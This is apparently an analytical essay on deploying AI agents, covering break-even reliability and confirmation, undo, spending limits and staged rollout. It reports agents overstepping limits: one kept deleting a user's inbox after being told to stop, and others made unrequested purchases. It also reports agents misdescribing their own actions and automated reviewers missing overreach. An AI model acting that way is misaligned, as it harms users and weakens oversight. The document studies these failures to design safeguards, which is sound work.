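ChatGPT agent, the successor to Operator, was a broad consumer product. It could build a financial model or buy the ingredients for a dinner party. The Information reported in *What Went Wrong With OpenAI's Year of Agents?* that the product reached four million paying weekly users around its launch in July 2025, about 11% of ChatGPT's paying users at the time. A few months later it had fewer than one million.

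OpenAI had wanted 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 68 million people, to use the agent. It halved its forecast of 2025 revenue from agents to $1.4 billion. The user numbers come from one unnamed person with knowledge of the project.

That person attributed the decline to people not quite knowing what to do with a general-purpose agent that uses a browser. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users* also gives confusion as the main cause, and adds that some users didn't know the agent existed. It mentions speed, reliability and security only as further problems. If this ranking is right, the decline favours narrow products mainly because people understand what they are for, and is much weaker evidence about costly errors.

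The ranking is weak evidence, though, since neither outlet cites a survey of the people who stopped using the agent. Failures alone could explain a drop of this size. If half of all failures drive a user away, as assumed earlier, an agent that succeeds 74% of the time would lose three-quarters of its users within ten tasks. Curiosity could also explain the drop, if most people tried the agent once or twice because it was new.

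Users' confusion about an agent is also hard to separate from the agent's unreliability. Someone who doesn't know what an agent does well is more likely to try it on something it does badly. After watching it fail, they might reasonably say they don't see what it is for.

OpenAI then turned to specialised agents such as Shopping Research, which recommends products. According to The Decoder, these agents are easier to understand, and they are more reliable because the team has fewer features to fit in. Mistakes by an agent that only recommends products also do less harm than mistakes by one that buys them.

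In March 2026, The Decoder reported that OpenAI was moving purchases out of ChatGPT's own checkout and into apps from partners such as Instacart and Expedia. The checkout had a clear purpose, but people had researched products in ChatGPT without buying them there. OpenAI had also needed to connect each retailer individually, and by February it still had no system for collecting state sales taxes. Adding a new type of action can therefore be slow and expensive even when the model can perform it.

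OpenAI has since offered both narrow and broad agents. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* gives examples of agents with a single job, such as preparing a report on a team's figures every Friday. The help page for OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* now says that the product is no longer available and directs users to ChatGPT Work, another broad agent. PPC Land's *OpenAI kills Atlas browser, folds it into new ChatGPT Work agent* reports that OpenAI built ChatGPT Work around Codex, which began as a tool for programmers.

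OpenAI estimated that ChatGPT Work and Codex together had 10 million weekly users by July 2026 (The Next Web, 2026), so breadth alone probably doesn't explain why ChatGPT agent failed.

### Apple's delayed Siri

In June 2024 Apple announced a version of its voice assistant, Siri, that could draw on a user's personal information and take actions inside apps. Apple had planned to release these features in April 2025, but on 7 March it postponed them to "the coming year", according to Bloomberg's *Apple Delays Siri Upgrade Indefinitely as AI Concerns Escalate* (2025). A longer version of the report, The Star's *Apple delays Siri upgrade indefinitely as AI concerns escalate* (2025), adds that senior executives had found in their own testing that the features didn't work properly, or as advertised. Some people in Apple's AI division thought the company might have to rebuild them from scratch.

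A Siri executive told an internal meeting that the technology worked properly only two-thirds to 80% of the time, according to a Bloomberg report quoted by Willison (2025). In June, Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, publicly explained the delay by saying that the first version "just doesn't work reliably enough to be an Apple product" (The Verge, *Craig Federighi confirms Apple's first attempt at an AI Siri wasn't good enough*). Apple set a new target of 2026, according to AppleInsider's *Apple's AI rollout leaves Siri behind*.

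The Siri delay is better evidence than ChatGPT agent that unreliability can stop a product, because Apple itself gave unreliability as the reason. It is weaker evidence that unreliability leads to narrow products. By the break-even rule, a free assistant that succeeds 80% of the time is worth using when a failure does less than four times as much harm as a success does good. The grocery and restaurant tasks would meet that condition, so Apple might have released Siri for a few such tasks and held back the rest, but it postponed the whole set of features.

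Apple may have had good reasons. It had already advertised the features, and a reduced version could also have disappointed customers. One bad experience with Siri might also make people think less of their phones, and the break-even rule leaves out that harm unless Apple adds it to L.

### The case for a broader agent

People use a broad agent more often. In the household above, an agent for groceries and restaurants does 64 tasks a year, while one that only books flights does two. By the next trip, the user may have forgotten how the flight agent works or that they have it.

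Learning to use one agent also takes less time than learning to use four. Suppose a better flight agent gets 98% of bookings right, which gains the user $12.50 per flight. If setting it up and learning to use it takes 20 minutes, worth $10, most of the gain from the first flight is gone. A household that already uses an agent for groceries could add flights with little extra effort. Setup time matters little when spread over many uses, so this argument is strongest for tasks that people do rarely. But rare tasks, such as booking flights and making large payments, are often the ones with expensive mistakes.

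Leaving a task out also means that a fallible person has to do it. By the earlier comparison of error rates, someone who books the wrong flight more than about 2.8% of the time would be better off with the agent in the example, even though it does so 7% of the time. For the rent, the threshold is 0.4%. A builder who excludes both tasks protects careful users but leaves careless ones worse off. Letting each user decide might not solve this, because few people know their own error rates.

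General-purpose models are becoming more capable, which is another argument for breadth. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) describes a test in which an agent can call on specialised models. In one task, general-purpose models have already overtaken the specialist model, so the agent does better if it ignores the specialist. In other tasks the specialist is still ahead, and the agent has to work out which kind of task it has.

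Software written for one kind of task still helps, too. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) compared a general agent with one designed for ARC-AGI-3, a test in which agents must discover the rules of unfamiliar games. The general agent scored lower, even with GPT-5.6 Sol.

The specialised agent had the same information about the games as the general agent, but a more organised way of working through them. Rodionov gave the general agent one part of that organisation, a script that restarted the game after a loss, and this closed about 34% to 60% of the gap between the two agents. The general agent already had instructions for restarting, but it did better when ordinary software did the restarting. One hypothesis is that stronger models will need less of this help.

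A builder can, however, use a general-purpose model in a narrow product. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 14 used off-the-shelf models without further training, and most of the 20 still gave their agents a fixed sequence of tasks. The builder in the example could switch to a better general model as soon as one comes out, but still limit the agent to groceries and restaurants until it passes the tests for flights and bills.

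## Adding confirmation, undo and hand-over to a person

The builder in the last example left out flights and bills because the agent's mistakes on them cost too much. A check before the agent pays might make those tasks worthwhile again. If a check costs v, mostly in the user's time, and catches a share d of the errors, the average value of a task is

pB − (1 − p)(1 − d)L − v

and the required success rate is

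p > ((1 − d)L + v) / (B + (1 − d)L)

Suppose the user spends ten minutes, worth $5, checking each flight and catches 90% of the wrong bookings. Wrong bookings then cost $4.20 per flight on average instead of $42. The average result changes from a loss of $18.75 to a gain of $14.05, and the required success rate falls from 96% to about 76%.

A check helps less with the $2,000 rent payment. If it takes two minutes, worth $1, and also catches 90% of errors, the average result improves from a loss of $8.01 to a loss of one cent. Paying the rent by hand takes only four minutes, so the check uses up half the time the agent saves.

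The formula assumes that a caught error costs nothing more than the check. If correcting a wrong booking takes another 20 minutes, that adds only about 63 cents per flight. The result depends much more on the assumption that users catch 90% of errors. With a $5 check, the flight breaks even only if users catch at least 57% of them.

### How many errors people catch

The lowest figure comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers, used to ask for permission before most actions. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers replaced one of these requests with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automated reviewer, a model that judges each action before it runs, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was arguing for a mode that relies on this reviewer. The testers were not working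 on their own projects, so they had less to lose than someone whose agent is about to spend their money.

People without a software background did better in an experiment on everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the user's request, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones and allowed 94% of the necessary ones. Some approvals of unrequested actions were probably deliberate. For example, most participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome.

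Errors are harder to catch when the result looks right. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to write short programs with an agent. Some of the agent's programs contained an error that the automatic checks did not detect, and participants had been told that the checks covered only the basics. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 undetected errors. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence in the program at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the error and 5.8 minutes where they missed it.

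A better display may not help people catch an agent's errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 people judged answers that an agent had found on the web, taking nearly four minutes per answer. They judged 77% of answers correctly with a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and 73% with the ordinary record of the agent's steps. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. But when they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new display (4.8 against 3.6 out of 7).

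The table shows how a $5 check would affect the flight booking if users caught wrong bookings as often as these participants caught other errors.

| Kind of error | Share caught | Average result per flight |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands | 14% | Loss of $18.04 |
| Hidden programming errors | 39% | Loss of $7.19 |
| Wrong answers from the web | 54% | Loss of $1.00 |
| Unrequested actions | 60% | Gain of $1.28 |
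| The share assumed above | 90% | Gain of $14.05 |

None of the experiments involved real flights, and a wrong date may be easier to spot than a programming error. But errors were much more common in the experiments than they would be with a good agent, so participants had more reason to look for them. A builder can directly measure the share of wrong bookings that users approve by planting some in a trial with no real payments.

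### How checking changes with experience

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic. Most requests are probably harmless, so this rate alone doesn't show carelessness. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, found that 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents gradually became more likely to approve it. They approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of code written by people did not rise over the same months. Yu and colleagues suspect habit, but they did not measure the code's quality, so some of the increase may be because the agents' code improved.

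A visible failure makes people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Although the numbers are small, Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants caught 12 of 24 hidden errors when the previous task had failed visibly, and only one of 11 when a correct task came in between.

Experienced users may also supervise differently. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new Claude Code users turn off all approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Interrupting works for programmers because they can usually restore earlier code. It's less useful for a payment, which may go through before the user reacts.

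### Confirmation before an irreversible step

A *confirmation* is a point at which the agent stops and a person approves or rejects the next action. It protects the user only if the agent stops, which Operator did 92% of the time. If users caught 90% of the errors they were asked about, they would catch only 83% of all errors (0.92 × 0.90).

Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting", but the agent began deleting messages from her inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. It's safer to have ordinary software outside the model withhold the payment details until the user approves.

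The user also needs to see what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had approved everything in advance, and in 31 the approval request was uninformative, often because it showed a command but not its effect on the files.

An agent's description of its work can be wrong too. For *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched people use agents to plan trips. One agent listed its action as clicking on 4 July, but the screen showed 9 July selected. A user who approved the description would have bought the wrong ticket. The confirmation should therefore take the date, airports, connection time and total price from the airline's page.

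A builder can also ask the user to approve a plan before the agent starts. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some users may have changed their minds after seeing the plan, but the difference suggests that people pay more attention to plans. An agent that books flights could begin by confirming the dates and budget. That would catch a misunderstood request, but not a wrong click later.

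### Delays and undo

An agent can wait a few minutes before it sends an email, or let the user cancel an order afterwards. A user who is happy with the result doesn't have to do anything. In the formula, d becomes the chance that the user notices the error in time, multiplied by the chance that the reversal works.

Suppose the restaurant agent sends a message with a cancel button after each booking. If the user spends ten seconds reading the message and catches half the errors, the average gain rises from $8.50 to $8.92. For a flight, the agent can send the itinerary immediately and state how long the user has to cancel for free.

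Undo fails if the user doesn't see the message, or if the effect has already spread, for example because someone has read the email. While the agent waits, a fare may rise or a restaurant table may be taken. The builder also has to keep a record of what the agent changed. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, found that only 20% logged or audited the agents' actions. It recommends checkpoints that let people reverse unwanted effects, so they don't have to catch every problem before approving an action.

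Most actions that agents take may be reversible. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its API were irreversible, though this estimate depends on how Claude classified them. Almost half of the actions were in software engineering, so the share could be higher for an agent that shops and pays.

### Spending limits and narrow permissions

A limit works even when nobody is watching. Rent usually goes to the same account every month, so the user can approve that account once and the software can block payments to any other. Suppose every payment that would have gone to the wrong account now fails instead, and costs the user a $35 late fee. At a 99.5% success rate, the user then gains $1.82 per payment on average instead of losing $8.01. Setup might take four minutes of the user's time, worth $2, but the user does it only once. If the landlord changes banks, the user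 has to approve the new account, and the agent must not be able to do so itself.

Limits don't catch errors that fall within them. Operator's $31.43 egg order would have passed any sensible grocery limit. A limit on each order won't stop an agent from placing the same order twice, so the builder also needs a weekly limit. If the limits are too tight, the agent will keep stopping to ask for exceptions.

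Users may not set useful limits when asked for general rules. In Yan's experiment, 35 participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. When the assistant then asked about an unrequested action, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% among people who had to approve everything. Overall they blocked about 40% of unrequested actions, fewer than the group without rules. Yan recruited some of the 35 later than the other participants, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Still, a builder might do better to ask a specific question, such as which account the rent goes to, than to ask for a general spending rule.

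### Drafts instead of finished actions

An agent can write an email or fill a shopping cart and leave the user to send the email or place the order. If the user forgets, nothing happens, which is safe for most emails but leads to a late fee if the draft was a rent payment. A draft also lets the user correct one item without rejecting the whole task. Several participants in an early study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wanted an option besides accepting or rejecting what the agent proposed.

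Drafts fail when people don't compare them with what they asked for. In the same study, an agent was asked to put a pizza in a cart, but the order ended up with garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three added items, and the participant believed the log, although the cart showed only two. Like a confirmation, a draft should show the shop's own page.

### Hand-over when the agent is unsure

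In a *hand-over*, the agent passes a task to a person instead of finishing it. Suppose the flight agent hands over 20 of every 100 bookings, and each hand-over wastes two minutes of the user's time, worth $1. If those 20 include six of the seven bookings it would have got wrong, the agent gains the user an average of $13.55 per request. If it picks the 20 at random, it loses the user an average of $15.20 per request, which is only a little better than never handing over.

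Even if the flight agent could tell its successes from its failures as well as the best agent in the Princeton tests, handing its 20 least confident bookings to a person would catch only about half of its failures, and the user would still lose about $1.60 per request. These estimates assume that the agent's confidence scores follow normal distributions.

Conditions that software can observe are therefore a safer trigger for a hand-over than the agent's stated confidence. The flight agent could hand over any trip that involves several airlines, or any payment page that returns an error. Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after its automated reviewer has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic reports that Claude Code also asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but cautions that it may not be asking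 at the right moments.

The person taking over needs to know what the agent has already done. If a payment page timed out, the hand-over message should warn the user to check whether the payment went through before paying again. Someone must also be available to take over. If the agent hands over a booking at midnight and the fare expires at 1 a.m., a user who is asleep will lose the fare, just as if the agent had failed.

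### Where to put confirmations

The builder should first reduce the loss with limits and undo, and then consider asking for confirmation just before any remaining action that is hard to reverse. A confirmation is worthwhile if it prevents more loss than it costs:

(1 − p)dL > v

Meeting this condition doesn't make the task worth delegating, so the builder also has to calculate the value of the whole task. If a 30-second check of the rent payment costs 25 cents and catches half of the errors, it saves $5 per payment on average, but the user still loses $3.26 by delegating the payment.

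For groceries, the same 30-second check would save 15 cents and cost 25, so the agent should order without asking. For the flight, suppose the user spends two minutes on a confirmation before payment and two more on the itinerary that evening, while cancelling is still free. If each look catches half of the errors that reach it, the safeguards give these results:

| Task | Safeguard | Result without it | Result with it |
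|---|---|---|---|
| Groceries | Weekly spending limit, no confirmation | Gain of $4.60 | Gain of at least $4.60 |
| Restaurant | Message afterwards with a cancel button | Gain of $8.50 | Gain of $8.92 |
| Flight | Confirmation before payment, second look the same day | Loss of $18.75 | Gain of $10.75 |
| Rent | Payments only to an approved account | Loss of $8.01 | Gain of $1.82 |

The flight result depends on users catching errors on the second look that they missed on the first. If they catch none, the gain falls to 25 cents. Users will probably miss a short connection both times, so the agent's software should reject such connections.

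The household in the earlier example gives its agent 78 tasks a year, two of which involve flights. If the agent asked for confirmation of every task, the user might be approving by habit by the time a flight came up. Under this rule, the agent routinely asks only about the two flights.

A confirmation can also protect people other than the user. One engineer described in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* lets the automated reviewer handle approvals for all his own coding, but reviews each action himself when the work affects other teams.

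### Whether constant approval defeats the purpose

One participant in the study by Zhou and colleagues said that if they had to check every step, "I'd rather do it myself." An engineer in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) similarly felt that following an agent too closely made him "more of a maintainer of AI" than a user who benefits from it. Approving every step can use up most of an agent's benefit. If the user spends two minutes approving each of the 20 steps in a flight booking, the approvals cost $20, which leaves only $5 of the agent's $25 benefit even if it makes no mistakes.

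Approvals can also be quick. Yan's participants approved or rejected 18 actions in 142 seconds, or about eight seconds each. At that speed, approving every action would hardly reduce the time an agent saves. The user's attention may be the larger problem, since people who answer many requests seem to read them less carefully. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, most developers found supervising agents demanding even when their workload fell.

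A few well-placed confirmations can even save time. Zhou and colleagues' model compares the time each confirmation takes with the time the user would otherwise expect to spend finding a mistake and having the agent redo the work. It works backwards from the last step to find the fastest schedule, which has more confirmations around steps that are likely to fail.

In an experiment with 48 people, this schedule cut the average time for a task from 265 to 229 seconds compared with checking only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it. It reduced the time by about 29% when the mistake came early, but increased it by about 4.5% when the mistake came late. Six of every seven runs contained a mistake. With a more reliable agent, there would be fewer mistakes to catch early, so the extra confirmations could take more time than they saved. The model also counts only time, but some mistakes,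 such as buying the wrong non-refundable ticket, can't be fixed by redoing the step. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions could require confirmation for high-stakes actions however accurate the agent is.

Software can do some of the checking instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that, in tests, the automated reviewer blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions but let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of these misses, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes. A flight agent's reviewer could check the date on the ticket against the request without taking any of the user's time, and leave the user to decide whether the trip makes sense.

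## Widening the agent's job after release

A builder who starts with groceries and restaurants can add other tasks later. If a better model raises the agent's success rate on flights from 93% to 98%, flights become worth adding. But tests on a copy of a booking site can't reproduce everything that users ask for or that airlines' websites do, so it is safer to add flights in stages and check the results at each one.

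### Adding a task in stages

The agent should first do the new task in *shadow mode*, which *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety methods, describes as working on real inputs while software blocks any outside effects. For example, users keep booking their own flights while the agent works on the same requests up to the payment page, and the builder compares its choices with theirs. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a guide to agents for small and medium-sized companies, treats shadow mode as the most important practice in its 90-day plan. Shadow mode can reveal missing data, fragile connections between systems, and corrections that employees have been making unnoticed.

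When the agent and the user choose different flights, someone has to find out why, because the user may have picked the wrong date. Even when they choose the same flight, both may have overlooked a short connection. Shadow mode also can't show what the agent does after it pays, such as whether it buys a second ticket when the confirmation page fails to load.

This stage takes longer for a provider with fewer customers. Testing the rent task requires 2,995 payments, which a provider with 10,000 households would reach within a month. One with 100 households would need two and a half years, and most of its evidence would come from repeated payments to the same 100 landlords.

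The builder then releases the task with a confirmation before each payment. Users correct some of the agent's mistakes at this stage, which can make it look more reliable than it is. Suppose the agent proposes a wrong flight 7% of the time and users catch 60% of those. Only 2.8% of completed bookings are wrong, which seems to meet the requirement, but the figure would rise to 7% if the builder removed the confirmation. The builder therefore has to count the agent's wrong proposals, including those that users approved. Checking a random sample of approved bookings will find some of the mistakes users missed. As in the earlier tests, the builder should count failures separately by severity.

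### When to remove the confirmation

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends relaxing approval requirements as agents demonstrate reliability, instead of fixing the level of autonomy in advance. However, the 96% success rate that makes flights worth delegating is too low for removing the confirmation. By the earlier rule, a confirmation is worthwhile as long as it prevents more loss than it costs. It stops being worthwhile when

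p > 1 − v/(dL)

where v is the cost of the confirmation and d is the share of errors it catches. For a two-minute confirmation that costs $1 and catches half of the errors, with a loss of $600 per error, the threshold is about 99.7%. At 98%, removing the confirmation would save the user $1 per flight but add $6 in losses. To show a 99.7% success rate, the builder needs about 900 bookings without a failure. For groceries, where a 30-second check costs 25 cents and an error costs $15, the threshold is only 96.7%.

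The threshold also falls if users stop reading the confirmation. If they catch only one wrong flight in 20, the confirmation is no longer worth $1 once the agent is 96.7% reliable. In that case it would be better to improve the confirmation than to remove it.

Chatrath and colleagues describe a more general way to choose the amount of review. The builder compares rules for when a person should review the agent's work, picks the one that meets the required success rate with the least review, and then tests that rule on new cases. In their audit of patient records, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 72.5%. To reach 76%, clinicians had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Claude Sonnet 5's. A builder who replaces one model with another that has nearly the same average accuracy may therefore need a different amount of review.

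If a person reviews only the finished result, the builder can compare these rules using saved records from shadow mode. But a mid-task confirmation changes what the agent does next, so the builder has to rerun the task.

*The Integrator Advantage* advises avoiding some uses altogether, including autonomous payment and dismissing employees. This is a reasonable default for a small company that can't measure rare failures, but it is probably too strict for a payment that software restricts to one approved account, as in the rent example.

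### When to withdraw a task

The builder should decide in advance what result will end the experiment. Suppose it checks flight bookings in batches of 100 and restores the confirmation step if six or more are wrong. An agent that is still 98% reliable will trigger this rule in about 1.5% of batches. One that has fallen to 93%, perhaps because an airline redesigned its website, will trigger it in about 71%.

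The provider can't wait for six failures when the agent is paying rent, because each one costs a household $2,000. It should suspend the task after a single payment to a stranger, until someone has found the cause. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) recommends establishing rollback procedures before release and keeping searchable records of the agent's steps for at least the whole rollout. Without those records, the provider may not know why the agent paid the wrong account.

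### Self-driving cars as a precedent

Self-driving cars are the closest precedent for this procedure. Their developers specify an *operational design domain*, the conditions in which a car may drive itself, such as particular roads, weather and hours. They can widen the domain as they gather evidence.

The largest body of public evidence comes from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving taxi company. Waymo's (2023) account of its first million miles without a human driver lists road types, traffic, pedestrian density, weather and hours of operation as conditions that may affect safety. By September 2025 its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025). By June 2026 the total was 271.3 million. The cars now add about 50 million miles each quarter, according to El Español's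 *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026).

Waymo calculates that its cars have had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82% fewer crashes with any injury. Its figures for injury crashes vary by city:

| City | Driverless miles | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers' injury crashes per million miles | Reduction |
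|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

Waymo's crash rate varies much less between cities than human drivers' does. The benefit of adding a city therefore depends largely on how often people crash there, just as the benefit of having an agent book a flight depends partly on how often the user would book the wrong one.

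The figures for human drivers cover ordinary streets, not freeways, and Waymo adjusts them for the parts of each city where its cars drive. They also include an estimate of injury crashes that people never report to the police.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. Over about 50 million miles, they had 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for humans, a 68% reduction, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and only 35% in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). In Waymo's own figures, San Francisco has the largest reduction of the three. The studies cover different miles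 and probably different kinds of crash, so a builder who copies this approach needs to define what counts as a failure before comparing results.

Severe failures take much longer to measure than mild ones. Human drivers have about 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles in Waymo's cities. Even with no such crashes, a company would need about 14 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its cars do better. Waymo's first million miles could provide almost no evidence about serious injuries. In Atlanta, its cars have had no serious-injury crashes in 8.6 million miles, but cars as dangerous as human drivers would have a 15% chance of the same record. The evidence there on injuries of any severity is much stronger, because Waymo's cars have had about seven injury crashes and human drivers would have had about 56.

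Waymo therefore can't wait for proof from each new city before it starts driving there. It relies partly on results from other cities and on a formal safety review with published acceptance criteria, which takes place before its cars are on public roads, according to Waymo (2026). An agent's builder can also use evidence from an old task if the new one closely resembles it. Experience with direct flights on one airline is some evidence of how the agent will handle direct flights on another, but experience with groceries is little evidence for either.

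The comparison is limited because Waymo has added places and conditions for one job, while a broad agent does many jobs. Software can't always determine whether a request falls within an agent's scope, whereas a map shows whether a street is inside Waymo's permitted area. US regulators also require Waymo to report its crashes, which lets outsiders check its analysis. Agent providers generally choose what to publish about wrong purchases.

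### Why coding came first

Software development was the first large market for agents. It made up almost half of the agent actions in Anthropic's data from early 2026, and no other field exceeded a few percent.

One reason is that programmers can find many mistakes easily. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied how people use Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other work. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, they describe software as a field where AI outputs are "comparatively easy to verify". An agent can run automated tests and correct its work before a person sees it. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, Osmani says programmers increasingly rely on evidence that the agent itself can produce, such as passing tests and screenshots.

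Programmers can also undo most mistakes because they keep code in version control, which records every change and can restore earlier versions. The user is usually an expert who can judge the result.

Suppose a programmer values an hour at $60, and an agent saves an hour when it completes a task correctly. It fails 30% of the time, and a faulty change that reaches customers costs $1,000. If nobody checked the code, the agent would cost the programmer an average of $258 per task. Now suppose tests and a ten-minute review catch 95% of the failures, and each one they catch costs $5 to discard. The agent is then worth an average of about $16 per task, and the success rate it needs to break even falls from 94% to 56%. An agent could therefore be useful for programming long before it was reliable enough to book flights.

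Tests and version control don't make programming safe in general, because tests miss some errors and restoring old code does not restore a deleted customer database. Coding also had the advantage that the companies that build agents employ many programmers, who could try the tools on their own work and fix what annoyed them. The market's early growth is therefore consistent with easy checking being important, but it doesn't show how much checking contributed.

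### The growth of general-purpose agents in 2026

Codex spread beyond programming during 2026. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported more than 5 million weekly users on 2 June, over six times as many as in February. About 20% of them, or about a million people, were knowledge workers rather than developers, and their number was growing more than three times as fast as the number of developers. The number of users who were not developers was very small in August 2025 and, according to OpenAI, had risen 137-fold among individuals and 189-fold in organisations by early June 2026.

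On 9 July OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, which carries out multi-step tasks across a user's apps and files. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026) gives most of the counts for the following weeks. OpenAI announced the September figure at its developer conference, and the Chinese news site Sina (新浪网) reported it in *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026).

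| Date in 2026 | Weekly users | Products in the count |
|---|---|---|
| End of May | 5 million | Codex |
| 12 July | 6 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work |
| Mid-July | About 8 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work |
| By 21 July | 10 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work |
| 29 September | More than 35 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work |

The Next Web attributes the counts of 6 and 8 million to Codex alone. However, the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) points out in *每天增长100万用户，Codex总算扬眉吐气了* (2026) that OpenAI's July announcements covered both products, so the rise from 5 to 8 million doesn't show how much Codex itself grew. OpenAI also encouraged use in those weeks by resetting customers' usage limits as it passed each million.

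All these figures are the company's own counts, and they measure use, not success. A user whose agent ruins a spreadsheet counts the same as one whose agent finishes a week's work. Early counts can also include many people who are only curious. ChatGPT agent had millions of users at launch and lost most of them within months. The September figure makes a similar collapse less likely, but it doesn't show how many of July's users were still using the agent.

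Agents also remained a small part of what people did with ChatGPT. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users, so the 35 million who used Codex or ChatGPT Work were about 3% of the total. In June, before ChatGPT Work existed, Johnston and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of active individual users had used Codex in the previous 28 days, compared with 17.3% of users in organisations.

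Anthropic has similarly broadened its products. Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, reached the web and mobile on 7 July and could finish tasks while the user's laptop was closed (Stan, 2026, *Claude Cowork comes to web and mobile*). In September Anthropic merged Cowork with its chatbot for individual subscribers on its Pro and Max plans. The combined product reached large organisations in October (Anthropic, 2026, *Claude Cowork and chat come together for Enterprise*). Google has launched Gemini Spark, an assistant that runs continuously and takes instructions through Gmail.

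### Whether narrow products were a passing stage

One interpretation of this growth is that companies kept agents narrow only until the models improved. Codex began as a programming tool, and people in other jobs took it up as soon as it could do more of their work. Users also gave it larger tasks. Johnston and colleagues estimate that the share of individual users who made at least one request worth more than eight hours of human work rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. An AI model estimated those hours from the text of the requests, so the figures include tasks that Codex may not have completed.

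OpenAI's own staff changed even faster. In January 2026, legal and recruiting staff did almost none of their AI work in Codex. By early April, Codex's share of that work, measured by the amount of text the models produced, was about 20%, and within another month it was about 75%. OpenAI was also running training sessions and collecting feedback at the time, so better models were not the only cause.

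Another interpretation is that agents have spread mainly into work that people review before it has any effect. OpenAI found that knowledge workers mostly use Codex to create reports, spreadsheets, presentations, contracts and similar work. Their fastest-growing tasks were data analysis, research and document preparation, according to Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026).

Claude Cowork shows a similar pattern. In a sample of 1.2 million sessions, 33.4% were for business processes and operations, such as turning scattered information into a report, and 16.4% were for slides, documents and proposals, according to Anthropic figures reported by the Chinese financial site CFi (中财网) in *Anthropic推Claude Cowork AI 用户多用于业务辅助任务* (2026). Anthropic promises users "You keep the final say" in its announcement of the merged product, *Claude Cowork and chat are now one Claude*.

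The break-even rule explains why agents could spread through this kind of work without becoming extremely reliable. If a good draft saves two hours, worth $60, and a bad one wastes 20 minutes, worth $10, the agent needs to succeed only about 14% of the time. This calculation hardly depends on the subject, so one agent can draft reports for lawyers, accountants and sales staff. The argument that costly errors favour narrow products therefore predicts much of how agents broadened in 2026. They gained many new kinds of task, but the published examples include few new kinds of irreversible action.

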